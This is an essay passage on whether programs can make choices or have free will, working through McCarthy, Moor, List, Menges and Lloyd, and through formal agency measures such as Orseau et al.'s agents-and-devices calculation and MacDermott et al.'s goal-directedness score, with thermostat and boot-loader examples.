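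His doubt may be too strong. A woman who keeps a promise even though she expects everyone would be better off if she broke it seems to care about the action itself. We could say she prefers a result in which she has kept her word, but then almost any preference about actions becomes a preference about results. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, allows that preferences can represent the expected value of states, of actions, or of pairings of the two. So ranking actions directly shouldn't disqualify the scheduler. It's less clear that the scheduler represents expected value. The woman thinks it would be better to keep her promise, whereas a deadline isn't an estimate of how good it would be to run a task. Programmers worked out that running the earliest deadline first would share the processor well, and the scheduler applies their rule, which makes it closer to the table than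 to the chess program.

### Samuel's checkers player

More than twenty years earlier, the philosopher James Moor had distinguished two senses of "making a decision" in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). In the narrow sense, it means just arriving at a decision, as when somebody picks a card for a magician. The boot loader decides in this sense, and so, in a way, does a tossed coin. In the broader sense, making a decision also includes the process that leads up to it, such as investigating and evaluating the options. Moor argued that some computers make decisions in this broader sense too.

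His main example was a program that Arthur Samuel wrote to play checkers (draughts). It couldn't follow every line of play to the end, which Samuel estimated would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves. Instead, it looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight.

Suppose the program gives a weight of 3 to being a piece ahead and 1 to each move it has available beyond its opponent's total. One line of play leaves it a piece ahead but with one move fewer than its opponent, which scores 3 − 1 = 2. Another leaves the pieces level but gives it four more moves, which scores 4, so it plays the second. If it keeps losing games this way, it might raise the weight for a piece to 6. The first line would then score 5, and the program would play that one instead. Samuel's program made similar adjustments as it played, sometimes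 against itself, and also tried out different features. It played badly at first, but by Moor's account it improved until it beat a champion.

Moor thought it made no difference that the program used a formula, since a person could use the same formula, only more slowly. He also rejected the objection that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so, which he said confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Many people might be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president of the United States has the power to. Voters give the president this power and use him to make decisions, but he still makes them. By the same reasoning, an AI agent may still make decisions when a clinic has delegated a job to it.

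Moor's broad sense is close to McCarthy's rule for checkers, but the two may disagree about other programs. Moor also discusses MYCIN, a medical program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw or an action to take if certain conditions held, and it could explain how it reached its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor counts the recommendations as decisions, and they look more like a doctor's decisions than a move in noughts and crosses does. But a program can apply such rules without predicting how the patient would do on each drug. If MYCIN worked entirely that way, McCarthy would have to say that it reacted and that the noughts and crosses program chose.

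### Habits, tempers and very small choices

McCarthy's rule also excludes much of what people do. A new driver may work out whether she has time to cross a junction before a van reaches it. After ten years of practice, she crosses without working it out. McCarthy says that practice is often meant to remove this step, because comparing consequences is too slow for many situations. But if she drives through a red light out of habit and hits a cyclist, we blame her, even though on McCarthy's account she made no choice at that moment.

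Snap actions raise a similar problem. When a man hits a colleague for insulting him, he may not have considered any alternative. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* (Wiegman, 2020) discusses recent attempts to explain emotional actions without mentioning goals. If any of these attempts succeeds, the man may have had no preferred result in mind to compare with others. Yet we would hold him responsible for the punch in a way we wouldn't if he had hit the colleague during a seizure.

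One reply is that people compare consequences more often than they notice. Moor points out that we can make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, and concludes that decisions needn't be conscious. His example would support this reply if the driver had weighed her options unconsciously, but not if practice had replaced the weighing with a direct reaction, as McCarthy says it often does.

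Another reply is that the blame lies with an earlier choice. The driver may have decided to set off tired, or noticed that she was getting careless and done nothing about it. People can change their automatic reactions to some extent, as when a coach helps a baseball player analyse his swing. McCarthy admitted to being "a sucker for knight forks and for redheads" and thought he should think more in both situations. But many of our habits formed before we could have known they would matter, so we can't always find an earlier choice to blame.

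A better reply separates having an ability from using it. McCarthy mentions the old M'Naghten test for insanity, under which a court asks whether the accused was "unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts". He says this is essentially his own criterion for free will, but the word "unable" makes it a different one. The driver could have considered what would happen if she didn't stop, but she didn't. We often blame people for failing to consider something, such as when a father forgets to collect his daughter from school. On this view, the driver is a choice machine that happened to react, whereas the table in noughts and crosses can only react. We may therefore blame people for some things they didn't strictly choose, as long as they were able to choose.

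The opposite objection is that McCarthy sets the bar for choice too low. He says that greedy John may be about as simple as a system with free will can get, and he rejects Dennett's view that free will requires complexity. A noughts and crosses program lacks what Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, describes as free will: a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which we have to protect from people who would like to turn us into puppets.

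McCarthy argues that it makes sense to study the simplest cases first, and that more free will can be added later. A chess program typically compares only the scores of its moves, while a person can compare their consequences in detail. A person can also think about the options as a whole, as chess players do when they call a position "cramped" because it has few moves that aren't disastrous. McCarthy's standard is low, but he thinks almost all computer programs fail to meet it.

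Still, the boot loader would need only a small change to count as making choices. Suppose its owner replaces the default with a note that tonight's backup will run if Linux starts and won't run if Windows does, and an instruction to prefer that the backup runs. The boot loader now compares the two results and starts Linux, as it always has. Its predictions are no cruder than the ones McCarthy wrote for greedy John, even if it seems odd that the boot loader now makes choices.

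The change still makes a practical difference. If the owner moves the backup to Windows and corrects the note, the new boot loader will start Windows without anyone specifying which system to start. With the ordinary boot loader, she has to work out herself that the default should change.

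## Can a program have real alternatives if its output is fixed in advance?

The boot loader with the note about the backup compares two results and starts Linux, which is enough for a choice by McCarthy's standard. But with that note and that instruction in its settings, it was always going to start Linux. It considers Windows every evening, and no evening could end with Windows running unless somebody changed the note first. Many people will feel that this makes the choice a sham. (That the owner, and not the boot loader, decided the backup mattered is a separate complaint.)

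The worry applies to any ordinary program. A program's state is everything the computer is storing for it at a given moment, and that state and the incoming input together determine the next state. If we ran the clinic's AI agent twice from exactly the same state, with the same inputs and no random numbers, it would read the same pages, write out the same reasons and install the same operating system both times. So it never seems able to do anything other than what it does.

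*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2014) sets out the argument as philosophers usually apply it to people. An action is free only if the agent can do otherwise. Determinism implies that the agent can't. So either there are no free actions or determinism is false. Determinism may be false, since quantum physics seems to leave some events open. But that possibility helps less with a computer, because engineers work hard to make it do the same thing every time.

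Compatibilists have to reject one of the premises. Some reject the first, and point to Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" and still seems to have acted freely. Others reject the second by reading "can" as a conditional, so that the boot loader could have started Windows because it would have done so if its instruction had favoured Windows. List thinks this conditional reading counts too many things as alternatives. If an obsession prevents a man from ever trying to do anything else, we wouldn't say that he could have done otherwise, even if he might have succeeded had he tried. Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions, which he wasn't prepared to do. List wants alternatives that are possible without any "if", even in a deterministic system.

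### Adding a roulette wheel

An easier way to give a program alternatives is to add a random element. In a 1951 broadcast, Alan Turing suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on "something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium". A year earlier, he had written that people sometimes say a computer with a random element has free will, but that he would not use the phrase himself. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who studies Turing's work, thinks his reasons are easy to guess. A machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped somewhere else, so it could not *voluntarily* have done otherwise.

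Suppose we give the boot loader a speck of radium and have it start Windows if an atom decays in the first second, and Linux if none does. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, both outcomes are possible even given the complete physical state of the world. But the note about the backup no longer affects which system starts. Lloyd (2013) remarks in *A Turing test for free will* that people flip coins when they can't make a decision themselves, and then the coin determines the outcome.

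In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) tries to keep the reasoning and add chance afterwards. On his definition, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another one at random. His example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it's raining, cycles if the sky is grey, and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day it first picks walking. Then a switch may trip, for reasons the agent may not know, which makes it pick at random from driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. Sanchis argues that without the random part the agent would be like a flight-booking program, and without the predictable part it would be erratic. But combining the two parts doesn't give the agent control in either case, because its action depends on the weather when the switch stays off and on chance when it trips.

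If chance did make a machine free, it would also matter whether the chance was real. Turing pointed out that a machine could use the digits of π instead of dice, and its behaviour would look just as random to anyone who didn't know. Language models typically pick each word by a weighted random draw, and the "random" numbers usually come from a fixed calculation too. An engineer could replace the calculation with a radioactive source, but it's hard to believe that this would make the model any freer.

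### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the same test to people, animals and machines. A system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of intentional states, such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- *Causal control*: its intentional states are the "difference-making causes" of what it does.

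These three conditions are meant to match what a court looks for. Courts don't ask whether the accused could have broken the laws of nature. Someone who plans a crime and carries it out meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker who hurts somebody doesn't.

The idea of a difference-making cause is more exact than it sounds. A person's intention is the difference-making cause of her action if two statements are true:

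1. If she did not have the intention, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had the intention in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

List's example is raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. He wouldn't raise it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would still raise it if he were sitting in a different chair. If one neuron had fired a moment later, the exact state of his brain would have been different, but he would still have raised his arm. So the intention explains the vote better than the exact state of his neurons does, even though the neurons carry out the intention.

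We could try something similar on the clinic's AI agent. Suppose something in it works as a goal of keeping patient records safe. Engineers could replace this with a goal of spending as little as possible and see whether the agent installs a different system. Then they could restore the original goal, change something irrelevant, such as the server's name, and see whether the agent installs the same system as before. If it does both, that is good evidence that the goal makes the difference.

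Alternatives are harder to test for. List argues that we already assume them whenever we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter had several to choose from and compared them. When we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction, we usually want to know why it did that *rather than stop*. If our best explanations of a system depend on its having options, List thinks we have reason to believe that the options are real, just as we believe in electromagnetism because it explains so much. But this doesn't explain how a program could have real options when its state allows only one next step.

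### Two detailed states, one set of beliefs and goals

List argues that what is possible for a system depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose that by nine o'clock the clinic's AI agent has narrowed the candidates to two, Birch and Cedar. It believes that both are secure, and its goal is to keep the records safe. Its memory also holds a count of the pages it has opened, which is unrelated to its beliefs and goals. Because of a quirk in the program, the agent will install Birch if the count is even and Cedar if it is odd.

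| | Counter at 9:00 | Beliefs and goals at 9:00 | Action at 9:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 40 | Both are secure; keep the records safe | Installs Birch |
| Second run | 41 | Both are secure; keep the records safe | Installs Cedar |

If we describe the agent in full detail, only one action is possible, because a counter at 40 always leads to Birch and one at 41 always leads to Cedar. If we describe only its beliefs and goals, the two runs are the same at nine o'clock and different five minutes later. Nothing at that level of description rules out either action, so both are possible there.

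List gives a formal version. A history *h* is the path a system takes through its states over time, and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the part of that path up to time *t*. A system is deterministic if, for any two possible histories *h* and *h′* and any time *t*:

*If h<sub>t</sub> = h′<sub>t</sub>, then h = h′.*

In a deterministic system, two histories that match up to some moment match for ever. An action is possible at *t* if the system performs it in some history that matches the actual one up to *t*. The detailed states of our two runs already differ at nine o'clock, so the runs don't break this rule. Let σ be the function that maps each detailed state to the agent's beliefs and goals. It gives the same result for both runs at nine. If the agent's beliefs and goals were also the same in both runs before then, the two histories match up to nine at the level of beliefs and goals and then branch.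 So a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another.

To explain why the higher level is the one that counts, List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. We can get from London to Paris by plane in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. When a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, List takes her to mean in view of his capacities as an agent. On his reading, somebody who replies that the whole physical history of the world left the murderer only one path has answered a different question. Others accept that the meaning of "could" shifts with context without accepting List's version. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, uses this idea to defend compatibilism but calls List's agent-level account "questionable".

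### A noisy thermostat

Even a thermostat can have this kind of openness. Suppose dust has settled on its contact, so that whether the circuit closes depends on exactly where the specks lie. The room is at 18 degrees, and the thermostat is in the state that McCarthy called believing the room is too cold. The heating comes on if the dust is in one place and stays off if it is in another. Each arrangement of dust has only one outcome, but the thermostat's "belief" and goal are compatible with both outcomes. At the level of beliefs and goals, then, the thermostat could have left the heating off, but nobody would say that the dust gave it a choice.

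Under List's third condition, the dusty thermostat lacks control because the same "belief" would not have turned on the heating in other similar circumstances. In a footnote to the earlier paper, List also considers saying that someone can do something only if it is possible at the level of agency *and* she would succeed if she tried. This would exclude outcomes that are possible but not up to the agent.

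The counter in the AI agent raises a related problem. Even if the agent reliably installs whatever it intends to install, its goals don't explain why it intended Birch and not Cedar. List discusses this as the objection that choices might be flukes, and replies that an action can be possible without being rational. Luther could have recanted, but only standing firm fitted his beliefs and values, so standing firm was not a fluke.

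This works less well for programs. Suppose the agent learns that Cedar no longer gets security updates, so its goals now clearly favour Birch. Cedar remains possible in the formal sense only if some detailed state with exactly these beliefs and goals would still lead the agent to install Cedar. We would call that weakness of will in a person but a bug in a program. List cites the fact that our theories allow for weakness of will as a sign that beliefs and preferences don't fully settle what people do. But a well-built agent that always acts on its comparison would have no such state, so it would have fewer alternatives than a faulty one. List accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would threaten free will, so he can't easily dismiss this result.

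He could say instead that the agent's options are whatever it compares before acting, which would include Cedar even in a program that never malfunctions. That account seems more sensible, but it is close to what McCarthy and Drescher already offered, and it doesn't need the argument about levels.

### The state it was actually in

Incompatibilists have a more direct answer to List. In *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, Menges (2021) imagines a woman called Afia who wants a drink of water. Either of two physical states could underlie her desire, one that leads to her getting up and one that leads to her staying where she is. She gets up, so she must have been in the first state, which could not have led to her staying. It seems natural to say that she could not have stayed, even though staying was consistent with her desire. Similarly, if the clinic's log shows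 that the counter stood at 40, then Cedar was possible for *an* agent with those beliefs and goals, but apparently not for this one on that morning. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue for the same link between the levels, from assumptions he thinks List is committed to.

Menges allows that "could" may have other everyday meanings, and asks which one matters when we blame people. He tests List's meaning with two imagined murderers. Charlie kills Afia to stop her from winning a Nobel Prize before he does. More than one physical state could underlie each of his thoughts, and some of those states would have led him to spare her. Dadi has the same thoughts and does the same thing, but, through no fault of his own, only one physical state could underlie each thought. By List's definition, Charlie could have done otherwise and Dadi could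 not. Menges finds it implausible that this difference makes Charlie blameworthy and Dadi not. Similarly, in the clinic example, if an engineer deleted the page counter because it served no purpose, and the agent then always installed Birch, it would be strange to think that she had removed the agent's responsibility for the choice.

John Daniel Wright, in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that the mathematics works. He objects that decision theory uses options to explain and predict what people do, not to determine who deserves blame, so its success doesn't show that we have the kind of control that blame requires. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, but Wright argues that free will as List defines it may not even be the right necessary condition. List still has a good account of why we talk about a program's options when we explain what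 it did, but he doesn't show that more than one output was possible given the same past, which is what the incompatibilist asked for.

### When someone finds a simpler explanation

List does not think that thermostats or chess computers have free will. We can describe a chess computer as considering its legal moves and choosing the one with the best score, but we can also describe it as a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning goals or options. In his view, we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than describing it without choices. That isn't true of the thermostat, and he thinks it isn't true of the chess computer either. It is often true of people, and it would be true of an AI system so complex that we had no other practical way to explain it. Frank Martela has used List's conditions to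 argue that some agents built on language models have free will.

List treats our need to explain a system by its beliefs and goals as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, which is where he departs from some of Dennett's writing. If agency consisted in that need, it would depend on how much we know. Suppose that the only workable explanation of the clinic's agent now refers to its beliefs and goals, and that next year a researcher publishes a short mechanical account of how it picks operating systems. It would be odd if the agent stopped being an agent on the day of publication. List compares the need for such explanations to a driving licence, which is a sign that you can drive, though losing it doesn't make you forget how.

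So the researcher's discovery couldn't destroy the agent's agency, but it might show that the agent never had any, depending on what kind of explanation she had found. List says that even if physics could explain all of human psychology, it wouldn't follow that people have no beliefs or make no choices, since we would only have learned how these arise. The same should hold for machines. A mechanical explanation counts against agency if it shows that the machine's supposed beliefs and goals play no part in its behavior, but not if it shows how the machine implements them.

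We don't need beliefs to explain what a thermostat does because, as Bennett argued, one mechanism, here the bending strip, covers everything the beliefs were supposed to explain. The chess computer is a harder case. A rule that maps positions to moves describes a table of stored moves just as well as a program that searches, so it leaves out how the program finds its moves. The rule is also hard to state without either listing an astronomical number of positions or mentioning how the program scores them. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scoring to state the rule, someone could argue that we haven't eliminated the choosing. McCarthy's view that such a program has a little free will therefore looks more plausible, even by List's own standard, than List allows.

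### Lloyd's test

None of this requires a free agent to be unpredictable. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know that he'll order something else in a restaurant, and he still chooses it. Lloyd, who works on quantum computing at MIT, thinks that unpredictability does matter, but mainly because we can't predict *ourselves*. He proposes a test in which a system asks itself four questions:

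1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider in this sense, but it fails the test because it is too simple to model itself or anything else. A computer's operating system passes, according to Lloyd. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them, and it has to allow for its own use of memory. Given enough memory, it could simulate any other computer. It has to run its scheduling procedure to find out what the procedure will select.

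Lloyd backs up the fourth answer with a proof. Imagine numbering every possible decider and every yes-or-no question, and writing the answers in a grid. The top corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | *Yes* | No | No |
| Decider 2 | No | *No* | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | *Yes* |

Suppose someone writes a program that can predict any entry in the grid. We could use it to build a contrary decider. For question 1, the contrary decider predicts decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. It does the same for question 2 with decider 2, and so on down the diagonal, so its first three answers are no, yes and no. The grid includes every decider, so the contrary decider must be in it, say as number 7,000. Then its answer to question 7,000 has to be the opposite of decider 7,000's answer, which is its own. That's impossible, so nobody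 can write the prediction program.

With no time limit, this is a version of Turing's result that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. Lloyd adds a version for deciders with a deadline, where failing to answer in time counts as no. A program can predict what these deciders will answer, but not always by the same deadline. If it could, the contrary decider could meet the deadline too, since reversing an answer takes almost no time, and the contradiction would return. So any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. Similarly, a decider that simulates itself to predict its own decisions generally takes longer than if it just decided.

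The proof rules out a method that can predict every decider, but many particular deciders are easy to predict. Anyone who knows the deadlines of the eligible tasks can tell which one the scheduler will run. If a program calculates digits of π for an hour and then starts Linux regardless of the digits, anyone who has read its last line can predict the result in a second. Lloyd accepts that many decisions are predictable, including some of his own. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife had known he would. "Longer" in the proof also means more steps of calculation, so a faster computer running a copy of the clinic's agent could reach the decision first.

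The test also concerns whether a system would *believe* itself free, which is different from whether it is free. A very simple device could print "yes, yes, yes, no" in response to any four questions. Lloyd says we needn't believe it, and that those who cheat on the test hurt only themselves. But the operating system has a similar problem. It passes because of what it could simulate, but nothing in the Linux scheduler resembles a belief about its own freedom, and Lloyd admits that current operating systems aren't set up to answer personal questions.

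Proudfoot argues that Turing saw less of a gap between seeming free and being free, because he thought a machine's free will depends partly on how people respond to it, especially on whether it surprises them. She compares this to colour. An object can be red because it looks red to normal people in normal light, even though none of its particles is red. For a machine, the normal observer would be something like a teacher who has trained it without knowing how it works inside. This makes freedom compatible with determinism, but it also means an engineer who can predict the machine's every move doesn't count as a normal observer, even though the engineer knows more about the machine than the teacher does.

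An incompatibilist can accept Lloyd's proof and Turing's surprise without changing her view. Lloyd himself says that she can take his results to explain why we have the *illusion* that our decisions aren't settled beforehand. As in Drescher's comparison with addition, we have to work out the answer, but only one was ever possible. If the incompatibilist is right, though, her objection isn't specific to machines. If the human administrator's brain is deterministic too, the administrator had no more real alternatives than the AI agent did. If it isn't, the incompatibilist still has to explain why its indeterminism is a better basis for choice than the random decay of a speck of radium.

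## Is there a test that tells an agent from a mere device?

List's criterion requires someone to judge whether treating a system as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than leaving choice out. Several groups of researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to replace this judgment with a calculation or an experiment. Their methods test for agency, meaning the pursuit of goals, but McCarthy's standard for choice requires more than that.

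### Rules and goals as rival predictions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. A *device* description goes straight from inputs to outputs, as in "if the room is below 20 degrees, turn on the heating". An *agent* description names a goal, such as "keep the room near 20 degrees", and predicts that the system will usually take whichever action serves it best. An observer records the system's inputs and outputs and then does the following:

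1. Give each description a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so that a description of *n* bits has a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>.
2. Multiply the weight by the probability that the description gives to the recorded outputs.
3. Add up the results for all the device descriptions to get *D*, and for all the agent descriptions to get *A*.
4. Calculate the probability that the system is an agent:

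*P(agent) = A / (A + D)*

The formula treats agent and device as equally likely before the observer sees the record. The weights matter because otherwise a rule that listed everything the system did would predict the record perfectly.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. Suppose, for example, that the rule takes 10 bits to describe, the goal takes 11, and both predict every output. The rule then has a weight of 1/1,024 and the goal 1/2,048, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one third. If a slightly different code described the goal in 9 bits, the probability would be two thirds.

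A thermostat that checks the weather forecast is easier to classify. Suppose it turned on the heating before the room got cold on four freezing nights. The short rule gives each early start a 1 in 10 chance, so the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. A longer rule that mentions the forecast predicts them all. The goal of keeping the room near 20 also predicts them, and its description doesn't have to get longer, because an observer who knows how houses lose heat can work out that an early start achieves it.

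| Description (all numbers invented) | Length | Weight | Probability of the record | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when the room is below 20 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1/10,000 | 0.0000001 |
| The same, but start early if the forecast is freezing | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 1 | 0.0000153 |
| Keep the room near 20 | 11 bits | 1/2,048 | 1 | 0.0004883 |

If we ignore all other descriptions, the probability that this thermostat is an agent is about 97%.

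Orseau and colleagues tried a version of the calculation on a simulated triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Device descriptions could refer only to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. Agent descriptions had four goals to choose from, one for each balloon. In the results below, a lower number means a better prediction, and each extra point means the record is about 2.7 times less probable under that description.

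| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that went straight to a balloon was therefore almost a thousand times more likely to be an agent than a device. The triangle that switched targets was classified as an agent only because the observer allowed for changes of goal. With a single fixed goal, the agent figure was 92.1, and the device description was more likely.

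A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues argue that it no longer seems to want to avoid walls once we know the simple rule behind its movements. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the rule. The comparison might have been as close as it is for the thermostat.

The answer also depends on how the observer scores the two kinds of description. If every possible program counts as a device, some devices will contain a goal and a planner and behave exactly as an agent would. Their descriptions are longer only by the bits needed to specify the planner, so the agent description can never be favored by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute. But agent descriptions aren't penalized for planning time, so almost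 everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. None of this is unreasonable, but a borderline thermostat could be classified either way depending on these scoring choices.

Even with perfect accounting, the calculation uses only behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept this and give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Without the program's search, the network goes directly from a position to a move, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its millions of numerical settings. The calculation also gives the same result for the table of stored chess moves as for the program that searches, because the two make identical moves. Anyone who agrees with McCarthy that only the searching program chooses will need a different test.

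### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example to argue that a record of behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, since a system can be perfect for some outcome by accident. It also objects that a system with a single yes-or-no output has such a short rule that no description of its goal could be much shorter.

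They illustrate the definition with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, and if it heads left, 30%. If an experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, heading left becomes the better policy. A mouse that switches to it, once it has had enough trials to learn about the ice, is an agent.

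Similar experiments can separate a goal from the means to it. The experimenter can make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals. But the proof assumes, among other things, that agents always do what is best for their goals, and real mice and people often don't.

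Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. With the dial at 20 and the room at 18, the thermostat switches the machine on and the room drops to 17. Because the room is still too cold, the thermostat leaves the machine on, and the room keeps getting colder. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if we told the human administrator that someone had swapped the installer's two buttons, she would press the other one.

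If the thermostat's designers had known that "on" would cool the room, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, for programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, they conclude that the training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. They regard this as an insight rather than a defect in the definition, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Dretske said something similar about the engineer who connected the strip to the boiler for her own reasons.

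The definition also seems to separate the two chess players. Suppose the rules change so that knights move three squares in a straight line. If we give the searching program the new rules, it will work out different moves. The table cannot use them, so it would keep playing the old moves until somebody filled it in again. A record of games under the old rules could not show this difference.

But a simple device could pass this test. We could build a thermostat that checks the room ten minutes after switching the machine on and reverses its rule if the temperature has moved further from 20 degrees. This thermostat would adapt to the swapped heater without help from its designers. It would still fail if someone moved its sensor into the fridge, so we would have to decide how many kinds of change a system must adapt to before we call it an agent.

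### Giving the thermostat a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) puts goal-directedness on a scale instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

In a simple version for the thermostat, the room is equally often too cold and too warm, and the goal is to bring it closer to 20. The observer imagines systems that pursue this goal with every possible level of skill, and assumes that each is otherwise as random as it can be. The observer then picks the one that best predicts the real thermostat and compares its predictions with those of a coin toss:

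*score = average log(probability given to what the system did) − log(1 / number of options)*

If dust on the contact makes the thermostat do the wrong thing one time in five, the best prediction is that it will be right 80% of the time. In natural logarithms, the average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, and the thermostat's score is the difference, 0.19. A clean thermostat that is always right scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the most any system can score on a single choice between two options. A thermostat that switches at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues get the same figures for a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80% or 100% of the time.

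They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A thermostat scores zero for the weather outside, and if we cut its wire to the boiler, it also scores zero for the room's temperature, although nothing inside the thermostat has changed.

In their experiments, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid along the edge of a cliff. Its score fell from 2.4 to 0.04 when the share of random moves rose from 10% to 60%. When they tested ideal policies and widened the target from one square to four, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9 for the widest target. They attribute the overall drop to the fact that doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying, since many policies would do well. Similarly, keeping a room above freezing in a mild climate is weak evidence that a thermostat is trying to do so.

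A system that always does the *worst* thing for a goal scores as high as one that always does the best, because either result is unlikely to be an accident. So the thermostat with the reversed heater still scores 0.69 for keeping the room near 20, even though it makes the house cold. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving such systems a negative score could fix this, but they keep the simpler version.

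The choice of goal matters more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score if the goal is to do what it does. For example, the ordinary boot loader scores 0.69 for the goal of having Linux running, which is as high as a two-way decision allows. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little, for the same reason. They recommend goals that concern the world beyond the system's outputs. Even then, a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right goal, and a high score doesn't show whether the system worked out the consequences of its actions, since the chess table would score exactly as well as the program.

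### Where does the thermostat end?

All of these methods need somebody to make certain decisions first. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They use four conditions for agency, drawn largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first choosing a "reference frame", and that the choice is arbitrary.

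A thermostat could be defined as just the box on the wall, or the definition could include the boiler. Kenton and colleagues got opposite answers about whether a thermostat is an agent when they considered it alone and when they included its designers. They also describe a learning program with one part that acts and another that estimates how good each action would be. The program counts as two agents with different goals in a detailed model, but as a single agent in a coarser one.

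Whether something is the source of an action depends on which variables we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the mouse's position as the decision if we leave out the mouse's choice of direction, and as the goal if we leave out the cheese.

Goals are even easier to attribute. Abel and colleagues note that we could say a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They also cite an old result about inferring goals from behaviour: a goal under which every outcome is equally good fits anything a system does, because no action is ever a mistake. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

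Adaptation is a problematic test because whether a system adapts depends on how we describe its rule and what changes we count. The self-correcting thermostat seems to adapt, since it reverses its rule when the heater changes. But we could also say that it has always followed one fixed rule, which is to do whatever has recently brought the room closer to 20. Even an ordinary thermostat adapts if we count any change in output, though not if the rule itself must change.

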